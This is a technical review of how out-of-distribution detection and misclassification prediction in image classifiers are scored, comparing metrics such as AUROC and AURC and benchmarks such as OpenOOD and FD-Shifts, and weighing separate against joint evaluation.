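# Joint evaluation of out-of-distribution detection and misclassification prediction in image classifiers

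## Two kinds of failure and how each is measured

An image classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands or millions of labelled photographs. A classifier can fail in two ways. It can give the wrong label to an image that belongs to one of its classes, or it can label an image that belongs to none of them, since no list covers everything people photograph. Researchers call images from the same source and classes as the training set in-distribution (ID), and images whose true class is not on the list out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection means identifying OOD images. Failure prediction, also known as misclassification detection, means identifying the classifier's mistakes on ID images.

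Both tasks support selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a diagnosis network that hands a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Researchers mostly evaluate the two tasks separately, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) proposes two joint metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

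Suppose a classifier has three classes: cat, dog and truck. It labels a photograph of a dog "dog", but it also labels a photograph of a cat "dog". It labels a photograph of an apple "truck", although it has no class for apples. A good selective system would accept the first prediction and reject the other two.

### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

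p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's label is the class with the largest p_k, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced its use as a confidence score for both tasks. The results below for the three images use made-up logits.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Label given | MSP | Energy score |
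|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.05, 0.94, 0.02 | dog | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| Cat | 2.0, 2.5, 0.0 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | dog | 0.59 | 3.02 |
| Apple | 0.5, 0.0, 1.5 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.63 | truck | 0.63 | 1.96 |

A threshold of 0.8 on MSP accepts the dog and rejects both failures. But the apple's MSP is slightly higher than the cat's, so no MSP threshold can accept all the ID images and reject the apple. A threshold on the energy score, shown in the last column, can do both. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, in effect a smoothed version of the largest logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. The energy score therefore contains information about the overall size of the logits that MSP lacks. Whether that information helps on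 real images is an empirical question.

MSP and energy are both post-hoc scores, which means that anyone can compute them from a finished classifier without retraining it. There are dozens of others. *OpenOOD v1.5* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) and *A noisy elephant in the room* by Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) both describe the common ones. Several work on the image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits:

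- KNN (k-nearest neighbours) measures the distance from the image's features to those of the closest training images, whatever their class.
- MDS (Mahalanobis distance score) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and takes the distance to the nearest class, allowing for how widely the features spread in each direction.
- ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features stray from the main directions in which the training features vary.
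- ReAct cuts off unusually large feature values at a ceiling, recomputes the logits and then takes the energy score.

KLM compares the softmax probabilities with an average profile for each class, and Gram checks the network's intermediate layers for unusual patterns. Most of these scores were designed for OOD detection, but each gives one number per image, so each can also rank a classifier's right answers against its wrong ones. MSP needs almost no computation beyond the network's normal forward pass, whereas KNN needs a stored set of training features to search through.

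### Scoring a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. An uninformative score gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. In failure prediction, the groups are the correct and the wrong predictions on ID images, and in OOD detection, they are the ID and the OOD images.

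The misread cat should score low in failure prediction, but high in OOD detection because a cat is a known class. MSP scores the apple above the cat, so the pair is wrongly ordered in the OOD test, although this does no harm to a user who wants to decline both images. To show this effect, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compute two further AUROCs, one for correctly labelled ID images against OOD images and one for wrongly labelled ID images against OOD images. They want both to be high, which is reasonable for a pure novelty detector.

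FPR at 95% TPR (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) measures performance at a single threshold. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat ID images as the positive class, so the FPR is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ID images through. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same under either convention. FPR at 95% TPR depends on the convention, so readers comparing published figures have to check which one each paper used.

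The remaining metrics describe what a user would get after accepting some images and declining the rest. Precision is the share of accepted images with a correct label. Recall is the share of the wanted images that the system accepts, and here definitions vary. If the wanted images are the correctly labelled ones, accepting everything gives a recall of 100%. Li and colleagues divide by all ID images instead, so recall can never exceed the classifier's accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and under their definition it reduces to

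F1 = 2 × (correct accepted) / (all accepted + all ID images).

Coverage is the share of images accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted images that are failures. Lowering the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, and AURC is the area under it. Suppose a classifier labels three of five ID images correctly. The table shows the images in the order they are accepted, highest score first.

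| Score of image admitted | Its label | Coverage | Selective risk | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | correct | 20% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.94 | correct | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.81 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | correct | 80% | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simplest estimate of AURC is the average of the five risks: (0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.25 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.197. The trapezoidal rule, starting from zero risk at zero coverage, gives 0.157, but with thousands of images the two methods give nearly the same result. The AUROC for the same images is 5/6, or 83%, because the correct image scores higher than the wrong one in five of the six pairs. The best F1 is 0.67, at a threshold that accepts four images.

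A score that ranked all three correct images first would have an AUROC of 100%, but its AURC would still be 0.13 because the two misclassified images must be included at the end. AURC therefore measures accuracy and ranking together, and a more accurate classifier can have a better AURC despite a worse ranking. AUROC does not account for the number of errors.

None of the risks in the table involves an OOD image. In a mixed test set, Li and colleagues count every accepted OOD image as a failure. Adding the apple to the five images and accepting all six raises the selective risk from 2/5 to 3/6 and lowers F1 from 0.60 to 0.55. Adding more apples moves both figures further, but AUROC would not change if the extra apples had the same spread of scores as the first ones.

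### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel described both problems in one paper, proposed MSP as a simple method for each, and tested it on them in separate experiments. For failure prediction, they trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and measured how well MSP separated right from wrong predictions on the test images. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, and the networks' error rates were 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7% respectively.

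For OOD detection, they tested the same kinds of network on images from other datasets. MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and CIFAR-100 images from the same photographs with an AUROC of 91%. The AUROC was lower, at 85%, for separating MNIST digits from letters in printed typefaces.

The MSP values were poor estimates of the probability that a prediction was correct. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean MSP of 80%, and an MNIST network gave random noise a mean MSP of 91%. MSP was much better at ranking inputs, because real digits generally scored even higher than the noise, with an AUROC of 90%. Later work therefore treats MSP as a score to threshold and seldom as a probability of being correct.

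The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how common each group is. On CIFAR-10, where about one prediction in twenty was wrong, MSP reached an AUPR of 43% for finding the errors, against 5% for a random score. That is a large gain, but MSP is still much worse at isolating errors than its 93% AUROC suggests. A system that flagged enough images to catch most of the errors would also flag many correctly classified images.

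Hendrycks and Gimpel are slightly unclear about which ID images they used in the OOD experiments, describing them once as the correctly classified test images and once as all test images. The random-score baselines fit the first description, because the ID share in the tests against Gaussian noise is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, even though both test sets contain 10,000 images. If only correctly classified images were used, no single test included both misclassified ID images and OOD images.

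### The OpenOOD v1.5 test sets

Papers after 2016 chose their own OOD images, which made results hard to compare. In response, Yang and colleagues released OpenOOD, a shared codebase and benchmark, in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues later revised it as v1.5. OpenOOD tests OOD detection and reports ID accuracy, but does not test failure prediction. Its two most relevant benchmarks here use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as ID sets. ImageNet-1K contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each benchmark has a near-OOD group, whose images resemble the training classes or are otherwise hard to tell from them, and a far-OOD group.

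The last column below gives π, the fraction of images that are OOD when the OOD set is added to the full ID test split, which has 9,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 45,000 for ImageNet-1K.

| ID set | Group | OOD test set | Content | Images | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | CIFAR-10 | objects and animals | 10,000 | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | TinyImageNet | objects and animals | 6,498 to 7,498 | 42–45% |
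| CIFAR-100 | far | MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 or 70,000 | 53% or 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | SVHN | house numbers | 26,032 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | Textures | surface patterns | 5,640 | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | Places365 | scenes | 33,773 or 35,195 | 79% or 80% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | SSB-hard | 980 other ImageNet categories | 49,000 | 52% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | NINCO | 64 hand-checked classes | 5,879 | 12% |
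| ImageNet-1K | far | iNaturalist | plants and animals | 10,000 | 18% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | Textures | surface patterns | 5,640 | 11% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 15,869 | 26% |

The ID splits are smaller than the original test sets because Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images for tuning, as well as 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that serve as test data. They also reserve 1,000 OOD images from TinyImageNet and 1,763 from OpenImage-O. That leaves 15,869 OpenImage-O images, the figure given in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*, part of a software library for OOD detection. The iNaturalist figure comes from the first version of OpenOOD. The SVHN and Textures figures match those in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which follows the OpenOOD splits.

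Many candidate OOD images show an ID class. If a classifier has a dog class, a TinyImageNet photograph of a dog is not an outlier, but a detector that accepts it would be scored as wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that more than half the images in some OOD test sets for ImageNet contained an object from an ID class. In response, they built NINCO and checked each of its images for ImageNet classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the OpenOOD teams removed images from TinyImageNet and Places365 that overlapped with CIFAR classes.

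TinyImageNet has 10,000 test images, and Yang and colleagues remove 2,502 of them for CIFAR-100, leaving 7,498. (The v1.5 paper mentions only the 1,203 images removed for CIFAR-10.) Removing the 1,000 tuning images as well leaves 6,498, or somewhat more if some of them were already among the 2,502. For Places365, both OpenOOD papers report removing 1,305 of 36,500 images, which leaves 35,195. But *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) lists an overlap of 1,305 images with CIFAR-10 and 2,727 with CIFAR-100. Removing 2,727 leaves 33,773, the number that *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark modelled on OpenOOD, uses with CIFAR-100. The 1,305 was probably carried over from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The two totals differ by about 4%, which changes little.

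The number of MNIST images in the test set greatly affects the results. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and *Neuron Activation Coverage* uses only the test images. Li and colleagues must have used more. They report a best F1 of 27.2% for MSP on CIFAR-100 plus MNIST, with a type of classifier that is about 77% accurate on CIFAR-100. The best F1 over all thresholds can't be lower than the F1 from accepting every image. With 9,000 ID images and 10,000 digits, that F1 is 2 × 6,960 / (19,000 + 9,000), or about 50%. For it to be as low as 27.2%, the test set must contain at least about 33,000 digits. Li and colleagues most likely used all 70,000 MNIST images, which is consistent with this minimum.

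"Near" and "far" also have slightly different meanings in the two benchmarks. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues group the sets by content, so other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that rule, so they group its sets by how well existing detectors do on them, which makes near-OOD images harder by construction. The first version of OpenOOD grouped the sets differently, counting iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near. On CIFAR-100, where difficulty played no part in the grouping, MSP does slightly better on the near sets (an average AUROC of 80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%). On ImageNet-1K, with a standard network called ResNet-50, it averages 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far ones.

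These group averages give each OOD set equal weight whatever its size, and AUROC does not depend on π. Both set size and π affect a metric that pools the two kinds of failure. The CIFAR-100 classifier in OpenOOD v1.5 is 77.25% accurate, so it makes about 2,050 errors on its 9,000 test images, compared with 26,032 OOD images from SVHN and perhaps 70,000 from MNIST. The ImageNet classifier, at 76.18%, makes about 10,700 errors, nearly twice the number of images in NINCO or Textures. A pooled failure score would therefore mostly measure OOD detection on SVHN and MNIST, and error detection on NINCO and Textures.

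## The case for scoring the two tasks separately

Separate scores avoid mixing the two kinds of failure. Some researchers defend separate scoring with arguments about the failures themselves, but much of it is done by convention.

### Novelty and error

Whether an image is OOD depends on the image and the list of classes, while whether a label is wrong also depends on the classifier. A photograph of an apple is OOD for every classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but a better classifier might correctly label a cat that another one mislabels. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call OOD detection a "model-independent problem" and separate the decision to reject an image from labelling it. A different model can then do the detecting. Some of the detectors they test work on the raw image without using the classifier, so it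 would make little sense to grade them on one classifier's mistakes.

The line between known and new classes is not always clear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, and left out classes such as the viola, which people confuse with the violin. They also point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), defines OOD images by their labels but adds a second definition that depends on the model: inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

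The two tasks also have different ideal solutions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues give the best rejection rule for each, for someone who knows the true probabilities. To catch errors, accept image x if

max_k P(class k | x) ≥ 1 − c,

where c is the cost of declining an image and an accepted error costs 1. To catch OOD images, accept x if

p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) > π / (1 − π),

where π is the OOD share. The error rule depends on how clearly one class beats the others. The novelty rule depends on how common such an image is among ID images compared with OOD images.

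Suppose each image is a single number. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. OOD images are uniformly distributed from −10 to 10. π is 0.5 and c is 0.2.

| Image | Highest class probability | Density ratio | Error rule (at least 0.8) | Novelty rule (above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.6 | reject | accept |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | accept | accept |
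| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.0002 | accept | reject |

The image at 0 is a hard ID case, midway between the classes. The image at 6 is far from both classes but much closer to one of them, so its class probability is nearly 1. Each rule accepts the image that the other rejects. Real scores only approximate these quantities, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. On CIFAR-100, with a 110-layer network, MSP had an AUROC of 84.9% for failure prediction, compared with 76.8% for the energy score, which was designed for OOD detection.

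### Different responses and an unknown OOD share

The distinction matters most when a system responds differently to each failure. An image from a new class may justify collecting similar images and adding the class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky name data collection and continual learning (updating a model as new data arrive) as the purposes of new-class detection. A hard image from a known class needs a person who can pick the right label from the existing list. A faulty camera needs repair, whatever its images show. The distinction helps little if every image the system declines to classify goes to the same reviewer.

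Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that each task needs its own estimator. One of their examples is active learning, in which a system chooses which images people should label next. It uses separate estimates of what the model has yet to learn and how ambiguous the image is. In their ImageNet tests, the Mahalanobis method was the best OOD detector but could not tell right from wrong predictions on ID images. The OOD images were corrupted ImageNet photographs, not images of new classes, and the method had trained on corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The result shows that a specialised score can do best on one task and fail at the other, but it is weak evidence about which score is best for detecting new classes.

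Separate scoring also avoids a guess about π, which nobody knows before deployment. In the novelty rule, π changes the threshold but not the ranking of images by density ratio. If π were 0.75 in the example above, the threshold would rise from 1 to 3 and the novelty rule would reject the image at 0 as well. Researchers can therefore report AUROC without choosing π, whereas a joint metric requires them to choose it. Shafaei and colleagues instead measure accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and leave practitioners to account for how often OOD images occur and how serious mistakes are. This is a sound way to compare detectors, but practitioners still have to choose a threshold, and they can't do so from AUROC.

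### The role of convention

None of these arguments is needed to explain why most papers report only one task. Li, Sha and colleagues note that each task has its own benchmarks, algorithms and research community. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that even OOD detection and open-set recognition had developed largely in isolation, although both aim to spot classes that were absent from training. When they tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other, so the separation had little to do with the problems themselves.

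Convention also shapes the choice of metric. Zhang and colleagues define a formal risk for OOD detection but instead report AUROC, AUPR and FPR at 95% TPR, which they describe as established metrics. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues define failure prediction on ID images alone and argue that it matters because most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes. But they also write that the two tasks "should be considered in a unified manner". They use the narrow definition to isolate a neglected problem and do not present it as a full account of what users need.

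### What each test leaves out

Zhang and colleagues say an ideal classifier should recognise whether an image belongs to a known class and, if it does, label it correctly. They call the first task the "unique focus" of OOD detection. Their test therefore treats every ID image as one to accept, so a detector is penalised for giving a low score to a cat image that the classifier mislabels.

Including misclassified ID images in the test can reverse a comparison between OOD detection scores. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four OOD sets. With all ID validation images in the test, MSP's FPR at 95% TPR was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's. With only the correctly classified ID images, it was 16.55%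 better. The network and the OOD images were the same in both tests, so the misclassified ID images caused the reversal.

Other detectors show the same effect as MSP. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports CIFAR-10 results for several detectors, all of which separated OOD images much better from correctly classified ID images than from misclassified ones. A poor OOD detection result may therefore mean that a detector misses new classes, or only that the classifier makes many mistakes and the detector gives them low scores. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) makes the related point that common OOD metrics do not reflect accuracy on the inputs a system accepts.

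The failure test, by contrast, contains no OOD images, so it cannot measure how well a score rejects them. In the example above, an image at 6 would almost never appear among the ID images, so the test could not detect that the class probability there is nearly 1. A score could rank every correct ID prediction above every wrong one and still accept any number of OOD images, such as apples.

### Whether classifier-based scores measure novelty

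Scoring OOD detection separately would be most useful if the detectors measured novelty, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual ones do not. A classifier learns only what helps it distinguish its own classes. Scores such as MSP and energy therefore measure its uncertainty about the label, and feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution.

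A small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) reached 95% accuracy. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cat images, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Label uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is OOD. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels are uncertain even though the images are clearly ID. The AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 60%. Conversely, images in the "Striped" class of Textures received confident labels, and the scores did little better than chance at separating them from ID images. Across 14 ImageNet models, when thresholds for MSP, energy and similar scores were set to accept 95% of ID images, they also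 accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much of this error a better score could remove by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and its error was still over 5% with the largest model they tried. They call this remaining error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result because a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features. Choosing which features to use was also a problem. Using the OOD images to select the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other OOD sets.

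Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the OOD images in training resembled those in the test. Modelling the ID images alone doesn't easily solve this, because the novelty rule depends on the ratio of two densities and such a model estimates only one. In one experiment, a model that fitted the ID features better was worse at detecting OOD images.

The argument supports treating novelty and error as different quantities. It also weakens the usual reading of OOD benchmarks, because a high AUROC for MSP may mean only that the new images happened to confuse the classifier. Scores such as MSP are still often useful, however. The three-class network is an extreme case, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

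### The limits of AUROC

Even for OOD detection alone, AUROC omits information that users need. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that it measures whether ID and OOD scores overlap but not how far apart they are. A detector can have an AUROC of 100% whether the gap between the two groups is wide or tiny. If the gap is tiny, a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many mistakes.

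"Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance" proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to distinguish detectors that AUROC rates equally. It requires OOD scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve plots the share of ID images wrongly flagged and another plots the share of OOD images missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. For example, two of the paper's hypothetical detectors both have an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs are 5.2% and 42.7%.

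The areas simplify. The first equals the mean score of the ID images, and the second equals one minus the mean score of the OOD images, so

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2.

AUTC therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score would usually change the AUTC, even though the same accept-or-reject decisions would still be possible. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to scale, weights both kinds of mistake equally, and may penalise a well-calibrated score. AUTC is useful for spotting fragile thresholds but is a doubtful basis for ranking detectors whose scores have different scales.

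Their complaint about thresholds is harder to answer. Benchmarks treat each OOD set as a separate problem, whereas a deployed system needs one threshold for every image it receives. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the images in each OOD set, so it changes from set to set. The first OpenOOD paper avoids this by setting the threshold on ID images alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ID data or on separate OOD validation images and using it for every test set.

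### The objection from the user's side

A user who acts on a wrong prediction suffers the same harm whether the image was out-of-distribution (OOD) or an in-distribution (ID) image that the classifier mislabelled. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. They consider OOD detection an unnecessary proxy for this, since anyone with labelled test images can directly measure how well a monitor catches errors. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise describes general agreement that a good system should both reject OOD inputs and be accurate on the ID inputs it accepts.

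Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. In at least half of their 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's failures, all of them errors on ID images. The share it misses rises as OOD images become rarer, so a perfect OOD score is weaker evidence of safety when few OOD images appear in use. With the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets, a perfect detector would miss about 7% of failures on CIFAR-100 plus SVHN, but about 65% on ImageNet-1K plus NINCO, where the classifier's errors on ID images outnumber the OOD images.

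Two scores can also rank classifiers differently, leaving it unclear which to choose. For example, Li, Sha and colleagues found that training with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, improved OOD detection but worsened failure prediction.

The argument for scoring the tasks separately is that a joint score doesn't show why a system fails. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared MSP with Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as the score, on 13 ImageNet networks. Max-Logit was better at separating ID images from ImageNet-OOD images, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8% for MSP. When they counted both misclassified ID images and OOD images as failures, MSP was better, with 86.9% against 84.1%. The reversal was puzzling because a good score should rank the OOD images low in both tests.

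Examining correctly labelled in-distribution (ID) images, mislabelled ID images and out-of-distribution (OOD) images separately explained why Max-Logit did better in the OOD test. Max-Logit and maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the OOD images almost identically, and MSP ranked the correct predictions slightly higher. Max-Logit's advantage came from ranking the classifier's mistakes higher, the opposite of what a user would want. MSP had the better pooled score and was the better method for avoiding wrong answers, but only the breakdown showed that Max-Logit was no better at finding new classes.

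This supports separate scoring, though with different groups from those in the standard tests. One score would compare correctly classified ID images with misclassified ID images, and the other would compare correctly classified ID images with OOD images. Together they would cover both failures without penalising a detector for rejecting misclassified images. A third score, comparing misclassified ID images with OOD images, matters only to users who respond to the two failures differently.

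## The case for one failure-detection test with one confidence score

Some researchers want a single test because every accepted wrong answer harms the user in the same way. The test pools all the inputs, marks each answer right or wrong, and measures how well one confidence score ranks the right answers above the wrong ones. In the earlier three-image example, a score passes if it ranks the dog first, regardless of how it orders the cat and the apple.

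### Three faults in the separate tests

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed argument for using one failure-detection test with one confidence score. Papers on failure prediction, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation mostly share the stated aim of catching a deployed classifier's wrong answers. But the fields use separate tests, in which Jaeger and colleagues find three faults.

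The usual metrics do not allow a fair comparison of all the relevant methods. Some confidence methods change the classifier itself, so they are tested on different sets of errors. A method could raise its failure-prediction AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors were easy to detect. ConfidNet, an add-on network that estimates the probability of the true class, had a better published AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Its AURC, where lower is better, was 0.067 on CIFAR-100, against 0.073 for ConfidNet, and was also slightly better on CIFAR-10.

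The second fault is that tests of failure prediction and OOD detection cover too few kinds of failure. They mostly leave out images of known classes in an unfamiliar style or of poor quality, although such images cause many errors in practice.

The third, to which Guérin and colleagues also object, is that OOD tests measure how well outliers are detected instead of wrong answers. The outlier label is also subjective for images of known classes, because no exact amount of blur turns a photograph of a dog into an outlier. Whether the classifier got the photograph wrong can be checked against the true label. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no wrong answers to count.

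They recommend using AURC as the main metric for all four fields, testing on a wide range of images, and comparing with the best methods from each field.

### Corrupted and restyled images of known classes

Under the single test, the system should accept an image of a known class whose appearance has changed only if the classifier still labels it correctly. For example, it should accept a blurred dog labeled "dog" but reject one labeled "truck". Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this a model-specific view, because the same image may be right to accept for one model but not for another. For images of new classes, the rule agrees with the usual OOD label, since any class the classifier predicts is wrong.

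However, what counts as a new class depends on the task. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) point out in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* that a cat-and-dog classifier doesn't need to reject an unfamiliar breed of dog, but a breed classifier does.

Judging a confidence score only by how well it flags wrong answers has two weaknesses. A hospital may want to know that a new scanner has changed its images before the classifier starts making mistakes, but a score earns no credit for that warning. The classifier can also be right by luck. A two-class model labels about half of all unrecognisable images correctly, and those count as answers to accept.

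### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts around six training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue images (CAMELYON) and a regrouped version of ImageNet (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, it covers three kinds of change:

- Corruption: 15 types, such as noise and blur, at five strengths, applied to CIFAR images.
- Unseen sub-classes: for example, a species of ape that was absent from training, for a classifier whose classes are "ape" and "bear".
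- New classes: either close to the original task or far from it, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals.

They tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, mostly with five training runs each. The table gives the transformer's AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, when CIFAR-100 is the training set.

| Test images | MSP | Max-Logit | Mahalanobis |
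|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| New classes: SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

MSP is best in the first three rows, where the classes are known, and the OOD scores do better with new classes. Jaeger and colleagues write that, with one exception, the advantage of OOD methods vanishes when the new classes are close to the original task. Mahalanobis distance did better with the transformer, beating MSP in three of the four tests of that kind.

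Their main finding is that no specialised method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. Those baselines include MSP averaged over dropout runs, so the finding does not make plain MSP the best choice everywhere. A method that does much better than another on one test can also do much worse on a different test. On ordinary CAMELYON images, the convolutional network had an AURC (lower is better) of 10.1 with plain MSP and 4.1 with DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an extra option to abstain. On unseen sub-classes of the same data, the AURC was 143 with MSP and 218 with DeepGamblers.

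When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities to exactly 1, which weakens the MSP baseline because it can't rank those images against each other. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for failure prediction from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published gains over MSP on such models may partly reflect this rounding error.

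FD-Shifts applies one metric to a series of separate tests rather than to a single pool, and does not specify how to weigh the tests against each other. In its new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues remove the misclassified ID images because including them would dilute the focus on new classes, so each test contains only one kind of failure.

### A single pool

Kim and colleagues pool all the images into one task, which they call unknown detection. Correctly classified ID images count as "known", while misclassified ID images and all OOD images count as "unknown". In their smaller benchmark, they train a ResNet-18 on 40 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. They use images from the other 60 classes as near-OOD, and scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise as far-OOD. In the larger benchmark, they train a ResNet-152 on 200 ImageNet classes, with images from 200 related classes as near-OOD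 and images of food, objects and places as far-OOD.

The comparison covers MSP and ten other methods, five of which appear below. Deep Ensemble averages five networks. Outlier Exposure trains the network to assign low confidence to a set of extra images, and the energy method here also fine-tunes on extra images. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input. The figures are again AURC times 1,000.

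| Method | CIFAR, all failures | CIFAR, ID errors only | ImageNet, all failures | ImageNet, ID errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 773 | 75 | 586 | 42 |
| Deep Ensemble | 732 | 47 | 570 | 30 |
| Outlier Exposure | 740 | 94 | 576 | 34 |
| Energy | 762 | 162 | 625 | 74 |
| ODIN | 802 | 89 | 590 | 45 |
| ReAct | 802 | 90 | 618 | 67 |

Deep Ensemble performed best in all four columns. ODIN and ReAct, both designed for OOD detection, performed worse than MSP in all four. Kim and colleagues conclude that testing a method on one task alone is misleading, and the table supports this conclusion.

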